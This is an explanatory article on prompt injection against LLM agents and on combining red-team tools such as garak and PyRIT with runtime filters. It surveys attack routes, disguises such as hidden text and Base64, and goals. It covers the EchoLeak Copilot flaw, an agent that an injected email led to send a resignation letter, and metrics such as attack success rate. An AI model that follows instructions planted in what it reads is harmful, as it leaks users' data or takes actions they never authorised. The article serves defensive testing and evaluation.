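# Red-team testing and runtime filtering as combined defences against prompt injection in LLM agents

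## What prompt injection is and where it can be stopped

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The name dates from 2022. At first the typical harm was a bad answer from a chatbot. Companies have since connected language models to mailboxes, browsers and file stores, so an injection can now lead to a payment, a deleted folder or a leaked contract. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection as the top risk to applications built on language models.

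Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can take actions through tools, such as reading mail, browsing or running code. Developers defend agents mainly by attacking them before release to see how they behave, and by screening what they read and do once they are running. Because of how agents handle text, neither defence is reliable alone.

### How an agent takes in text

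A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most agents build on this operation. The agent starts with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the user's request. It may fetch relevant documents from a database, and may reason in writing about what to do next. The model then produces either a text answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a tool with given arguments, for example to search the files for last year's budget or send a message to a particular address. Ordinary software runs the tool and appends the result to the model's existing text. The model continues from this longer sequence, and the loop repeats until the model produces an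 answer for the user.

Every tool result is also input to the model, so whoever wrote a web page or email that a tool returns adds text to the same sequence as the developer and the user. Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieval databases as something in between, but all of these share a single context. Developers put separators between them. Because separators are only more tokens, they can make the model more likely to treat the next passage as data but cannot prevent it from treating that passage as a command.

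Older software had a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries mostly solved this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no equivalent, because inside the model there is no category of "data" or "instruction", only the next token. Training can make a model tend, perhaps strongly, to prioritise the system prompt, but it cannot provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel made the same diagnosis at a London-area trade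 conference in June 2026, saying that no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges for system prompts, user queries and retrieved content.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Direct prompt injection arrives through the user's own input, as when someone sends a shop's customer-service bot a message that makes it abandon the shop's instructions. Indirect prompt injection arrives through content that the agent reads, such as a web page, email or tool result. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. The recruiter is the user here, and the applicant has no access to the system.

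Jailbreaking is a different problem, in which the user is the attacker and tries to make the model do something its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim.

Direct injection and jailbreaking both come through the chat box, and writers distinguish them differently. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, list a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak among their examples of prompt injection, while Wang and colleagues left jailbreaking papers out of their survey. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which would exclude most direct injection, yet the company also reports test results for direct injection. The difference that matters for defence is that direct injection overrides the operator's instructions, while jailbreaking overrides the limits that the developer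 trained into the model. For agents, indirect injection is the main concern, because the attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to put text where the agent will read it.

### A hostile email, step by step

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI office assistant that can read incoming mail, search company files and send messages. Each morning, an employee asks it to summarise the new mail and draft replies. One morning, a message arrives from an outside address and appears to be from a supplier. It contains ordinary sentences about an invoice, along with a passage intended to make the assistant find a confidential contract and send it to the attacker.

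Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes a similar case, in which a vendor inquiry contains instructions in white text, invisible to the user, that direct the agent to forward confidential mail. The assistant also has all three features of what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Fogel considers the trifecta a useful rule of thumb for limiting damage but, Poireault reports, warned that attacks have worked with only two of the three features.

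The developer's first chance to stop the email is in testing, before the assistant is released. The developer fills a trial mailbox with hostile messages, gives the assistant ordinary requests and records what it does. If the assistant sends out the contract, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or remove a tool. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack found this way. The company's automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox. The user had asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used attacks from this testing to train a new version of the agent, and strengthened the safeguards around it.

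Once the assistant is live, the employee makes the usual request, the model issues a tool call to read the mailbox, and the mail server returns the hostile message. Before the message enters the model's context, it can be inspected by a runtime filter, a component that checks text while the agent is in use and passes, flags, alters or blocks it. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters the model's context in its browser agent. Such a filter has a good chance of catching a crude override but a poorer chance of catching a well-written pretext. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by false stories, and input filters do not usually catch the fully developed ones. Judging the supplier's email correctly might require knowing whether the employee had really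 agreed to send a contract, which the email itself cannot confirm.

If the filter passes the message, the outcome depends on the model's own resistance. Anthropic trains this resistance with reinforcement learning, exposing the model to injections in simulated web pages and rewarding it for refusing to comply. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail here, because its safety training leads the agent to refuse. A model that resists would summarise the invoice, perhaps mention the odd request, and do nothing else.

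A model that follows the injected instructions produces one tool call to search the files and another to send the contract. Both are structured requests that other software has to carry out, so an action check (a rule or approval step applied to a tool call before it runs) can block them. The check might refuse any attachment to an address outside the company, or it might ask the employee to confirm. It needs only the recipient and the attachment, so it can work even when the email has not been recognised as hostile. David C favours deterministic safeguards like this and passes on the principle that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An outside supplier may not search the company's contracts, so neither may the assistant while it handles the supplier's mail. This makes the assistant somewhat less useful, since it could no longer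 answer a supplier's honest question from the files.

Action checks can also fail. Fogel described attacks in which a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed. An employee who has to confirm every message may also stop reading the confirmations. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences that worked on the text, the model or the execution of tool calls. None combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay, which is the practical reason for using several at once.

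### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot resembles the office assistant in the example. It works inside Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs and draws on the user's mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could make it disclose internal data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

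The flaw potentially exposed everything Copilot could reach: chat histories, OneDrive and SharePoint documents, Teams conversations and data the organisation had preloaded. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration had left most organisations at risk, though there was no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer. In the public record reproduced by GCVE (2025), Microsoft rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 7.5. The scores differ because Microsoft judged that the flaw reached beyond the vulnerable component and allowed some alteration of data, while the database's scorers accepted neither point.

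Reddy and Gujral list three defences that Microsoft had in place for Copilot. On the input, a classifier screened incoming text for injection attempts. On the output, a filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy stopped the page from loading content from unapproved domains. The attack got past all three, and because it needed no click, no user had a chance to refuse it. This is a single case, and skilled researchers spent about three months preparing it. It proves that every layer of a defence can fail against the same attack, but nobody has published how many cruder attacks the same layers had stopped.

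The repair took about five months, which Gruss considered very long for a flaw of this sort. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and deployed a fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. It published the advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral also describe changes that strip certain links and embedded images from incoming external content. A year later, in June 2026, Microsoft published an advisory with the same title, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), for another Copilot flaw that could let an attacker obtain information over a network. Microsoft classes that flaw as command injection, a broader category than prompt injection.

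### Two numbers for judging a defence

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker achieves their goal. The choice of unit can change the result greatly. Suppose a tester devises 20 scenarios for the office assistant and sends 10 hostile emails in each, 200 in all. The assistant leaks a file six times, across five scenarios. A vendor could accurately report the ASR as 3% (6 of 200 attempts) or 25% (5 of 20 scenarios).

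A low success rate per attempt can also leave a high overall risk when an attacker can easily try many times. If each email had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who sent 50 would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, about 78%. Real attempts are not independent, but more attempts still give the attacker a better chance. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker, which changes its attacks in response to the defence, with 100 attempts per environment. It described a 1% attack success rate as a significant improvement that "still represents meaningful risk".

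The false positive rate is the share of harmless items a filter wrongly flags. If 1,000 ordinary emails pass through the assistant's filter and it flags 12 of them, the rate is 1.2%. A filter that blocked every email would reduce the ASR for email attacks to zero but have a false positive rate of 100%, so neither number means much without the other.

### Whether the problem can be solved

David C's post gives the NCSC's published view that it is "very possible" that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Engineers can normally repair one, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of the trick.

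Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C argues from the architecture of the models, whereas OpenAI stresses that adversaries will keep adapting. OpenAI is also more hopeful about how far the risk can fall, and its later results partly support that hope. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents an automated attacker that found successful indirect injections against the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, though this is a share of attempts, while the 84% is a share of scenarios. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the low figure describes resistance to an attacker the model was trained against. On indirect attacks, the kind that the office assistant faces, Sol's average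 failure rate was 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

OpenAI still plans to keep layered safeguards and live monitoring around its models. The NCSC also still emphasises containment. In interim advice from August 2026, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it asked organisations to run agents in sandboxes (isolated environments), with human oversight and tightly controlled access. David C's post goes further and argues that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

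## The kinds of attack that tests contain

A test can lower the risk only from attacks it includes. Published attacks have many overlapping names. "Indirect injection" refers to how the text arrives, "encoding attack" to how the attacker conceals it, and "data exfiltration" to what the attacker wants, so one email can be all three. Tests are easier to compare if each attack has separate entries for its route, disguise and goal. For instance, the supplier's message to the office assistant came by email, was disguised as invoice business and was meant to leak a contract.

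### Routes into the agent

The most direct route is the user's own message. An employee might type something that makes the assistant ignore the company's rules about who may see salary files. Outsiders can sometimes use this route too. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes links that open an AI assistant with the attacker's prompt already filled in, so one click submits it as if the user had written it.

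Attacks can reach the assistant indirectly through web pages, as when it looks up a supplier's website and finds an instruction among the delivery terms. Emails and documents can carry them too. For example, a colleague might share a draft contract in which one paragraph is addressed to the assistant instead of the reader.

All of these reach the model as tool results. Tools also return less obvious kinds of text, such as calendar entries, support tickets and error logs. Anyone who can send the employee a meeting invitation can put an instruction in its location field. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers 37 papers on attacks, and some of these attacks work through log files.

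Tool descriptions are a less obvious route for an attack. Before the assistant calls a tool, it reads a short text explaining what the tool does and which arguments it takes. If the company installs a calendar connector from an outside firm, whoever wrote that text can add an instruction, and the assistant will read it even if no hostile email arrives. Microsoft warns of data loss through "MCP tool poisoning". MCP is short for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

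Some assistants also keep notes between conversations. A document that the assistant reads on Monday could lead it to save a false note that the finance team has a new outside address. When the employee asks it on Thursday to send the accounts to finance, it could send them to that address. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) explains that, with memory, an attacker no longer has to succeed in a single prompt. The harm appears outside its original context, where defences are often weaker and investigators have more trouble tracing the cause.

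An injection can also come through another agent. If the assistant arranges meetings by exchanging messages with a supplier's scheduling agent, an attacker who has taken over that agent can put instructions in its replies. The last route is through images, such as a scanned receipt with text that is too faint for the employee to notice but that the model can read.

### Disguises

In an open override, the email tells the assistant, without disguise, to drop its task and do something else. Only 10 of the 37 papers rely on visible text like this, while the other 27 use injections meant to be hard to notice.

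Attacks that claim authority also give the injected text a false sender. The text might pose as a notice from the IT department, an afterthought from the employee or part of the system prompt. An attacker can also imitate the separators around trusted text. For example, the testing tool garak wraps some of its injections in imitation system markers.

Hidden or encoded text can let a model read something in a message that a person doesn't. Besides invisible white text, the supplier's email could contain a passage in Base64. This encoding turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits that a model may be able to decode but a keyword filter may miss.

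An instruction disguised as a normal step of the task is harder to tell from legitimate content. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice using the bank details in the supplier's email. The attacker may only need to make the assistant use the wrong account number in a payment that the employee did request.

Wang and colleagues call attacks that depend on the task in this way "context-aware", and they built a benchmark, AgentPI, around five of them:

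- Action switching makes the agent call a different tool from the one that the user named.
- Parameter manipulation leaves the tool alone and changes an argument, like the account number above.
- Branch divergence supplies a false fact to an if-then instruction. If the employee has said to reorder paper when stock is low, the email falsely reports that stock is low.
- Reasoning corruption interferes with a calculation or comparison, such as choosing the cheapest of three quotes.
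- Delegation exploitation applies when the user has told the agent to follow the instructions in a document. The attacker adds one that the user would never have wanted.

The strictest action checks in the AgentPI tests cut the success of two of the five kinds of attack, action switching and delegation exploitation, to near zero, but barely improved on an undefended agent against the other three. The checks verified whether the agent was allowed to make a call, and in those three attacks it was. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, so the exact rates may not carry over to current agents, but the reason the checks failed doesn't depend on the model.

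Some attacks apply pressure over several turns, which requires some kind of conversation. An outsider could send the assistant a harmless question about the contract, then a message that treats the answer as agreement to send the contract. A test probe in garak based on a method called GOAT has one model attack another over several turns, planning each message after reading the last reply. Garak's "agent breaker" probe also takes several turns, but according to garak's documentation it opens a new conversation for each. The attacking model learns from its failures but can't build on an earlier concession by the target, so the probe measures resistance to repeated attempts more than resistance to gradual persuasion.

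### Goals

The attacker behind the supplier's email wants the assistant to leak data. Other attacks try to make it take an unauthorised action that changes something, such as deleting a folder, approving a payment or inviting a stranger to a meeting. Data leaks often involve unauthorised actions too, because sending out a contract, for example, is itself an action that nobody authorised.

An attacker can change an assistant's answer without a tool call. The assistant's morning summary could describe a disputed invoice as approved, or recommend one supplier over its rivals. Using public web patterns and signals from its Defender security products, Microsoft found numerous real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories. When the assistant answers, a check on its actions has nothing to block, because the only output is text for the user.

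In the fourth class, the attacker tries to make the assistant reveal its system prompt. This may do little harm by itself, but the attacker can learn from the prompt which tools the assistant has and which rules it follows. Garak's probe for this uses direct requests, encoding tricks and role-play.

Attackers can also try to stop an agent from working, for example with an email that sends it into an endless loop. Wang and colleagues count only two papers on such attacks, and none of the 41 defence papers in their survey offers protection against them.

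### How OWASP and the 2026 survey divide the same ground

OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications puts direct and indirect injection together in its first entry, LLM01, regardless of how they are disguised. Some attack goals have their own entries, including disclosure of sensitive information and leakage of system prompts. The supplier's email would therefore fall under LLM01 for its method and under another entry for its result.

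OWASP's December 2025 list for agents groups attacks by what goes wrong in the agent. Its first entry is goal hijacking, in which the agent pursues the attacker's aim instead of the user's, as when an assistant abandons its summary to search for a contract. The second is tool misuse, in which the agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully. An assistant that pays the right invoice to the wrong account fits tool misuse better, though many attacks involve both.

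The agentic list includes stored memory and messages between agents, both routes in the classification above, as separate risks. A Microsoft (2026) post on the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source controls for agents, lists majority voting among models as the countermeasure for poisoned memory and encryption as the countermeasure for messages. Encryption can stop an outsider from altering a message in transit, but it can't help if an attacker has already taken over the agent that sends it, which is the case that matters most for prompt injection.

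OWASP's numbers change between editions, so teams that choose tests by number need to know which edition the number comes from. The agent breaker probe in garak has the tags LLM01, LLM07 and LLM08, but its documentation links to OWASP's 2025 page on excessive agency, which is LLM06. The tags match the previous edition, where LLM07 was insecure plugin design and LLM08 was excessive agency. In the 2025 edition LLM07 is system prompt leakage, so a team that selected tests by that tag could believe it had tested for leaks when it had tested something else. OWASP's *AI security testing* points testers to an arrangement by asset, impact and attack surface instead, which is closer to sorting attacks by goal and route.

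Wang and colleagues first classify attacks by how the attacker produces the text. In 23 of the 37 papers they survey, the attacker relies on judgement or rules of thumb: 16 use hand-written templates, three have a language model write the injection, and four use encodings or unusual file layouts. In the other 14, an algorithm searches for wording that works, which can be meaningless to a human reader. This distinction applies to all the disguises above. The survey found that defences and benchmarks still mostly use hand-written templates, which is a weakness in testing because a defence that stops those may have no effect on text that an algorithm has tuned.

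The survey also sorts the papers by route, goal and visibility, but its routes are broader: direct injection, indirect injection and supply chain, in which the attacker poisons a retrieval database or the model's training data. Web pages, emails and calendar entries all count as indirect. These categories are enough for following research trends, but a tester has to decide which mailbox or connector to put the injected text in. The tests discussed here largely can't cover poisoned training data, because they start with an already trained model.

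### What five testing tools cover

The table compares these classes with five tools. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes an open-source program with more than 190 test probes. PyRIT is Microsoft's framework for security researchers who attack finished systems, and RAMPART, built on it, is for engineers still developing an agent. The Agent Governance Toolkit includes "playbooks" of attacks on the controls around an agent. AgentDojo is an academic benchmark that puts injections in the data an agent's tools return.

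"Yes" means the tool includes an attack or worked example of the class. "Part" means it covers a related case, or can deliver the attack if the tester supplies it. A dash means no coverage was identified, and a question mark means coverage is unconfirmed.

| Class | garak | PyRIT | RAMPART | Toolkit playbooks | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Route** | | | | | |
| User message | Yes | Yes | Planned | ? | – |
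| Web page | Part | Yes | Part | ? | Yes |
| Email or document | Part | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Other tool result | – | Part | Part | ? | Yes |
| Tool description | – | – | – | ? | – |
| Stored memory | – | Part | – | ? | – |
| Another agent | – | – | – | ? | – |
| Image | Part | Yes | Part | ? | – |
| **Disguise** | | | | | |
| Open override | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Claimed authority | Yes | Part | Part | ? | Yes |
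| Encoding or hidden text | Yes | Yes | Part | ? | – |
| Normal step of the task | Part | Part | Part | ? | – |
| Several turns | Yes | Yes | Part | ? | – |
| **Goal** | | | | | |
| Leaking data | Part | Part | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Unauthorised action | Yes | Part | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Changing an answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Part |
| Revealing the system prompt | Yes | Part | Part | ? | – |

The rows for tool descriptions and messages from other agents have the fewest entries. Stored memory has nearly as few, even though Microsoft has seen attackers target it in practice. PyRIT is marked "Part" for stored memory because the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* examines how the framework supports tests for memory poisoning and tool misuse. The rating does not refer to PyRIT's own memory component, which stores the history of the test.

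The tests cover document attacks less fully than the document row suggests. For web pages and documents, PyRIT has worked examples that go through an outside system. Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection Attack (XPIA) via a website* uploads a hostile page for an agent to summarise, and Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA)* puts hidden text in a CV and submits it to an automated recruiter. Garak buries its instructions in CVs, financial reports and legal extracts, but pastes the whole text into the prompt. This tests whether a model follows a buried instruction, but not what an agent would do after fetching the same document with its own tools. The image row has a similar weakness, since garak's image probe tests for jailbreaking, not injection.

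RAMPART is narrow by design so far. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes its most mature coverage as injections in documents, emails, tickets and similar sources. Microsoft's *API Reference* lists fewer built-in parts than that suggests: one type of attack, one connector for planting files (to OneDrive) and one converter, which produces Word documents. A team has to write its own connector to test the office assistant's inbox, and has to supply any images it wants to test. Microsoft's *API Reference — Core Types* leaves attack strategies for direct injection and jailbreaking to a second phase of development.

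The toolkit has question marks because Microsoft describes it so broadly. *Tutorial 47* introduces the playbooks as adversarial attacks on "governance controls", which could involve almost any row. The tutorial also covers a scan of the system prompt for gaps in its defences against 12 known attacks. This scan examines the prompt's wording, so a prompt can pass it and still fail to protect a live agent.

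AgentDojo has the best coverage of attacks placed in tool results, but it covers disguised attacks much less thoroughly. When Wang and colleagues surveyed it in late 2025, its attacks were fixed templates and none was context-aware. They class it as "multi-turn" because the agent works through several steps, not because an attacker presses it over several messages.

A tool with a "Yes" in every row could still leave large gaps, because the table counts each class separately. Eight routes, five disguises and four goals make 160 combinations, and a tool can have a "Yes" in three rows without testing those three classes together. The scanner garak has probes for hidden text, buried instructions and an attack on an agent's tools, but the attack on tools goes through direct conversation. None of these probes would reproduce an attack in which hidden text in an email makes the assistant send out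 a contract.

Some of the 160 make little sense, and few teams could test all the rest. A team can narrow the choice by starting with the data sources that outsiders can write to. Microsoft's RAMPART framework supports this approach. Developers can mark each of an agent's data sources as writable by untrusted people or not, and the framework prioritises the writable ones when it generates attacks. For the office assistant, the mailbox would come well ahead of the payroll database.

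## How probe frameworks test a model

Once a team has decided which attacks matter most, it needs software such as Garak or PyRIT to send them in large numbers and judge the responses. Garak mostly runs known attacks from a catalogue, while PyRIT provides components that a tester uses to build an attack and then steer it. Microsoft built RAMPART on PyRIT.

### A garak run from start to finish

*Garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) takes its design from Nmap, a program that sends packets to the computers on a network and uses the replies to identify what is running on them. Garak's probes send prompts to a language model, and its detectors analyse the responses.

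A run begins when a component called a generator connects to the target. The generator delivers each prompt, returns the response, and handles logins and retries. The target can be a model on the tester's own computer, a commercial model reached over the internet, or a finished application that accepts web requests.

The tester then chooses the probes. By default, garak runs every active probe, including many that test for failures other than prompt injection, such as toxic language or invented software packages. A tester interested only in injection can select probes by family or OWASP tag. Some families run in a reduced form. For example, garak implements only part of PromptInject, a 2022 academic collection of attacks, and by default runs only a selection of that part, because running all of it would take thousands of requests.

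Optional components called buffs can paraphrase, translate or encode each prompt before garak sends it. Buffs help most with probes that have only a few fixed prompts, since a model that refuses one wording may accept another. All of garak's probes were in English at launch, so translation can also reveal weaknesses in other languages.

Garak sends each prompt five times by default because a model's output is partly random. A test probe with 50 prompts produces 250 responses, and according to garak's *Understanding detectors*, test probes often produce tens of thousands.

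There are too many responses for people to read, so automated detectors check them. Each detector looks for one kind of failure, using either keywords or a trained classifier. Every test probe has its own recommended detectors, and several can score the same responses. In a 2023 example from garak's *Reading the results*, the early model GPT-2 gave 20 responses to a test probe for profanity. One keyword detector passed all 20. Another, which looked for slurs about mental disability, passed 17, a failure rate of 15%. Garak marks a result as a failure even if a detector flags only one response, so the failure rate is more informative than the label.

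At the end, the tester has a web page summarising the scores, a "hit log" of the successful attacks and a detailed log of every prompt, response and judgement. The detailed log is the most useful for checking the detectors, because it includes the responses they did not flag.

### What the injection test probes measure

Garak's PromptInject probes put a command inside an ordinary request, and the attack counts as successful if the model repeats a set string. The indirect-injection probes bury an instruction in a longer text. For these, garak defines a trigger, a phrase the model is unlikely to produce unless it follows the instruction, and the detector looks for that phrase in the response.

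In one of these test probes, the text is a set of facts about the Eiffel Tower, and most of the triggers are false statements about it. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 passed on 215 of 256 responses (84.0%), an ASR per response of 16.0%. For the same probe and detector, AVID lists 253 passes out of 256 for Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B, an ASR of 1.2%.

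The false statement stands in for a more harmful action. A model that repeats it has followed an instruction from untrusted text, which is the weakness an attacker needs. The same model might still refuse to send out a confidential contract, because it may have been trained to refuse that specific act.

A pass is also ambiguous, because a model can pass by being less capable. In NVIDIA's sample results for encoded injections, ChatGPT was much more susceptible than an older GPT-3 model, which was vulnerable to only two of the encodings. The older model probably couldn't decode the others.

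### From pass rate to grade

The pass rate is the share of scored responses that pass, and the ASR is one minus the pass rate. Because pooling the responses in this way hides how much repeated tries help an attacker, garak also estimates "hit@k", the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. As garak's *Reporting* explains, the method comes from research on code-writing models. For a prompt with n responses, of which c are hits:

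hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of five responses is a hit, the result is 20% for one try, 1 − 6/10 = 40% for two tries and 100% for five. Garak averages these figures over all the prompts, so the results of a run with default settings always include the share of prompts that worked at least once in five tries.

When a result is based on at least 30 responses, garak adds a 95% confidence interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data. For Kimi's 41 hits in 256 responses, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 11.5% to 20.5%.

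Garak also compares the target with a reference group of other models. garak's *Calibration* lists the criteria for this group: recent models of various sizes, no more than two from any provider, and preferably with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. For each pair of test probe and detector, garak calculates the group's mean pass rate and standard deviation, and then the target's Z-score:

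Z = (target's pass rate − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the group's mean pass rate is 60% and its standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a target that passes 75% of the time has a Z-score of +1.5. The tool garak classes that as much better than average, although a quarter of the responses are hits. Because the group leans towards open-weight models, a high Z-score doesn't establish that a target is as secure as the best closed models.

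Garak grades the pass rate and the Z-score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). It can also combine the results into one overall score by taking the lower of the two grades for each pair of probe and detector, then giving the most important tier of probes twice the weight of the second tier. The indirect-injection probes are in the first tier and the PromptInject probes are in the second.

Garak's developers warn in *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* that relying on the overall score instead of the full report is a security risk "without exceptions". The score is comparable only between runs with the same version and settings, and a newer version of garak will probably give the same target a worse score. Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that treating garak's results as a benchmark would be "pointless", because testers customise each run and a failure that matters in one context may not matter in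 another. The scores are more useful for comparing a system before and after a change.

### Steering an attack with PyRIT

PyRIT has six main parts, which Microsoft designed to be interchangeable. Datasets hold prompts, converters transform them, targets receive them, scorers evaluate the outcome, and memory stores the results. The sixth part, the attack, coordinates the other five.

In the simplest case, PyRIT takes one prompt, runs it through any converters, sends it to the target and scores the response. A tester can stack converters, for example to translate an instruction into French and then put it in a Word document. To test indirect injection, the target can be a storage account instead of a language model, and PyRIT leaves a file there for an agent to read later.

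An attack over several turns usually needs a second language model to play the attacker. The tester sets an objective and, as Microsoft describes, can configure the attacking model, the converters and the scorer separately. The objective might be to make the office assistant reveal the terms of a confidential contract. The scorer judges whether each of the assistant's replies meets the objective. If a reply doesn't, the attacking model responds with another message. This continues until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit on turns.

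Attack strategies differ in how they choose the next message. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, while Tree of Attacks develops several lines of attack and drops the less promising ones. The framework's memory stores the whole conversation, so the tester can return to the point where the assistant began to comply and try a different approach.

Garak uses fixed prompts, so even a team with little experience of attacking models can easily repeat a test after each software update. If a model partly complies with an attack, PyRIT can exploit that with follow-up prompts, which a fixed prompt can't do. However, PyRIT's results depend more on the tester, so two testers could reach different conclusions about the same assistant.

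Derczynski and colleagues thought a fixed test plan could make an audit "brittle", so garak included an adaptive attacker from the start. They trained GPT-2 on conversations in which people had made a model misbehave, then ran it in conversation with seven other models. All seven produced toxic language, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. The experiment tested for toxicity rather than prompt injection, but it showed that even a weak attacking model can find failures when it responds to its target's replies.

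PyRIT has become more like a scanner. Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists a command-line scanner for repeatable tests and a graphical interface alongside the original framework. Version 1.0.0 also added techniques from garak, according to *PyRIT*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake.

### How detectors and judges err

Both tools depend on a component that decides whether an attack worked. String matching is the simplest method, but it misses compliant answers that don't contain the expected text. For example, one garak detector looks for a label that a well-known jailbreak prompt requires in the answer. If the model gives the forbidden answer without the label, the detector doesn't flag it. String matching can also produce false alarms. A model that warns the user about a hidden instruction may quote the trigger, and a simple search would count the warning as a successful attack.

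A language model used as a judge can recognise compliance in any wording, but it can also be wrong, for instance when a response opens with an apology and then does what the attacker asked. An attacker may also be able to manipulate the judge through a response that repeats part of an injection, because the judge has no more reliable way than the target to separate data from instructions. In PyRIT, such errors can also end an attack before it has succeeded or make the attacking model try something else after it has.

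The Stanford AIMS Lab, which treats red-teaming as a form of measurement, uses separate symbols for the judge in use and the true criterion. The gap between them can be measured by comparing a detector's verdicts with labelled responses. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* defines precision as the share of flagged responses that are real hits, and recall as the share of real hits that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

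F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Garak's developers rate a detector's F1 score as excellent if it is above 0.8 and good if it is between 0.6 and 0.8, but they have not evaluated every detector.

Even a "good" detector can distort the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a model follows the injected instruction in 100 of 1,000 responses, a true ASR of 10%. A detector with 70% recall that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses would catch 70 of those 100 and flag 18 of the 900 harmless ones, giving a reported ASR of 8.8%. Its precision would be 70/88, or about 80%, and its F1 score 0.74.

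This result is close to the truth only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. In the table's second case, the developer has retrained the model, and it now follows only 10 of the injections. In the third, a different model is as vulnerable as the one in the first case but words its answers differently, so the detector's recall falls to 30%.

| Case | Real hits per 1,000 | Real hits found | False alarms | Reported ASR | True ASR |
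|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 70 | 18 | 8.8% | 10% |
| Retrained model | 10 | 7 | 20 | 2.7% | 1% |
| Model with different wording | 100 | 30 | 18 | 4.8% | 10% |

Retraining cut the true attack success rate by 90%, but the reported rate fell by only about 70% because most of the remaining hits are false alarms. The third model appears almost twice as secure as the first, although the two are equally vulnerable. This second problem is harder to correct. Derczynski and colleagues noted that evaluating a detector precisely may require labelled responses from each model it scores.

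If a tester knows the two error rates for the model in question, the true ASR can be recovered:

true ASR = (reported ASR − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

For the original model, this gives (8.8 − 2) / (70 − 2), or 10%. Garak adjusts its confidence intervals for detector errors where measurements of those errors are available, and otherwise treats the detector as perfect. Testers can estimate the detector's error rates by labelling a sample of responses by hand. The sample has to include some responses that passed, because missed hits don't appear in the hit log.

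### The Cloud Security Alliance's evaluation of PyRIT

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, evaluated PyRIT for testing agents in June 2026, in a joint project with OWASP's AI Exchange. The evaluators installed it in an isolated environment, connected it to GPT-4 and Azure OpenAI services, and checked that it could hold and log multi-turn conversations. They then compared its features with what agent testing requires, including tests for role escalation, memory poisoning, goal manipulation and tool misuse.

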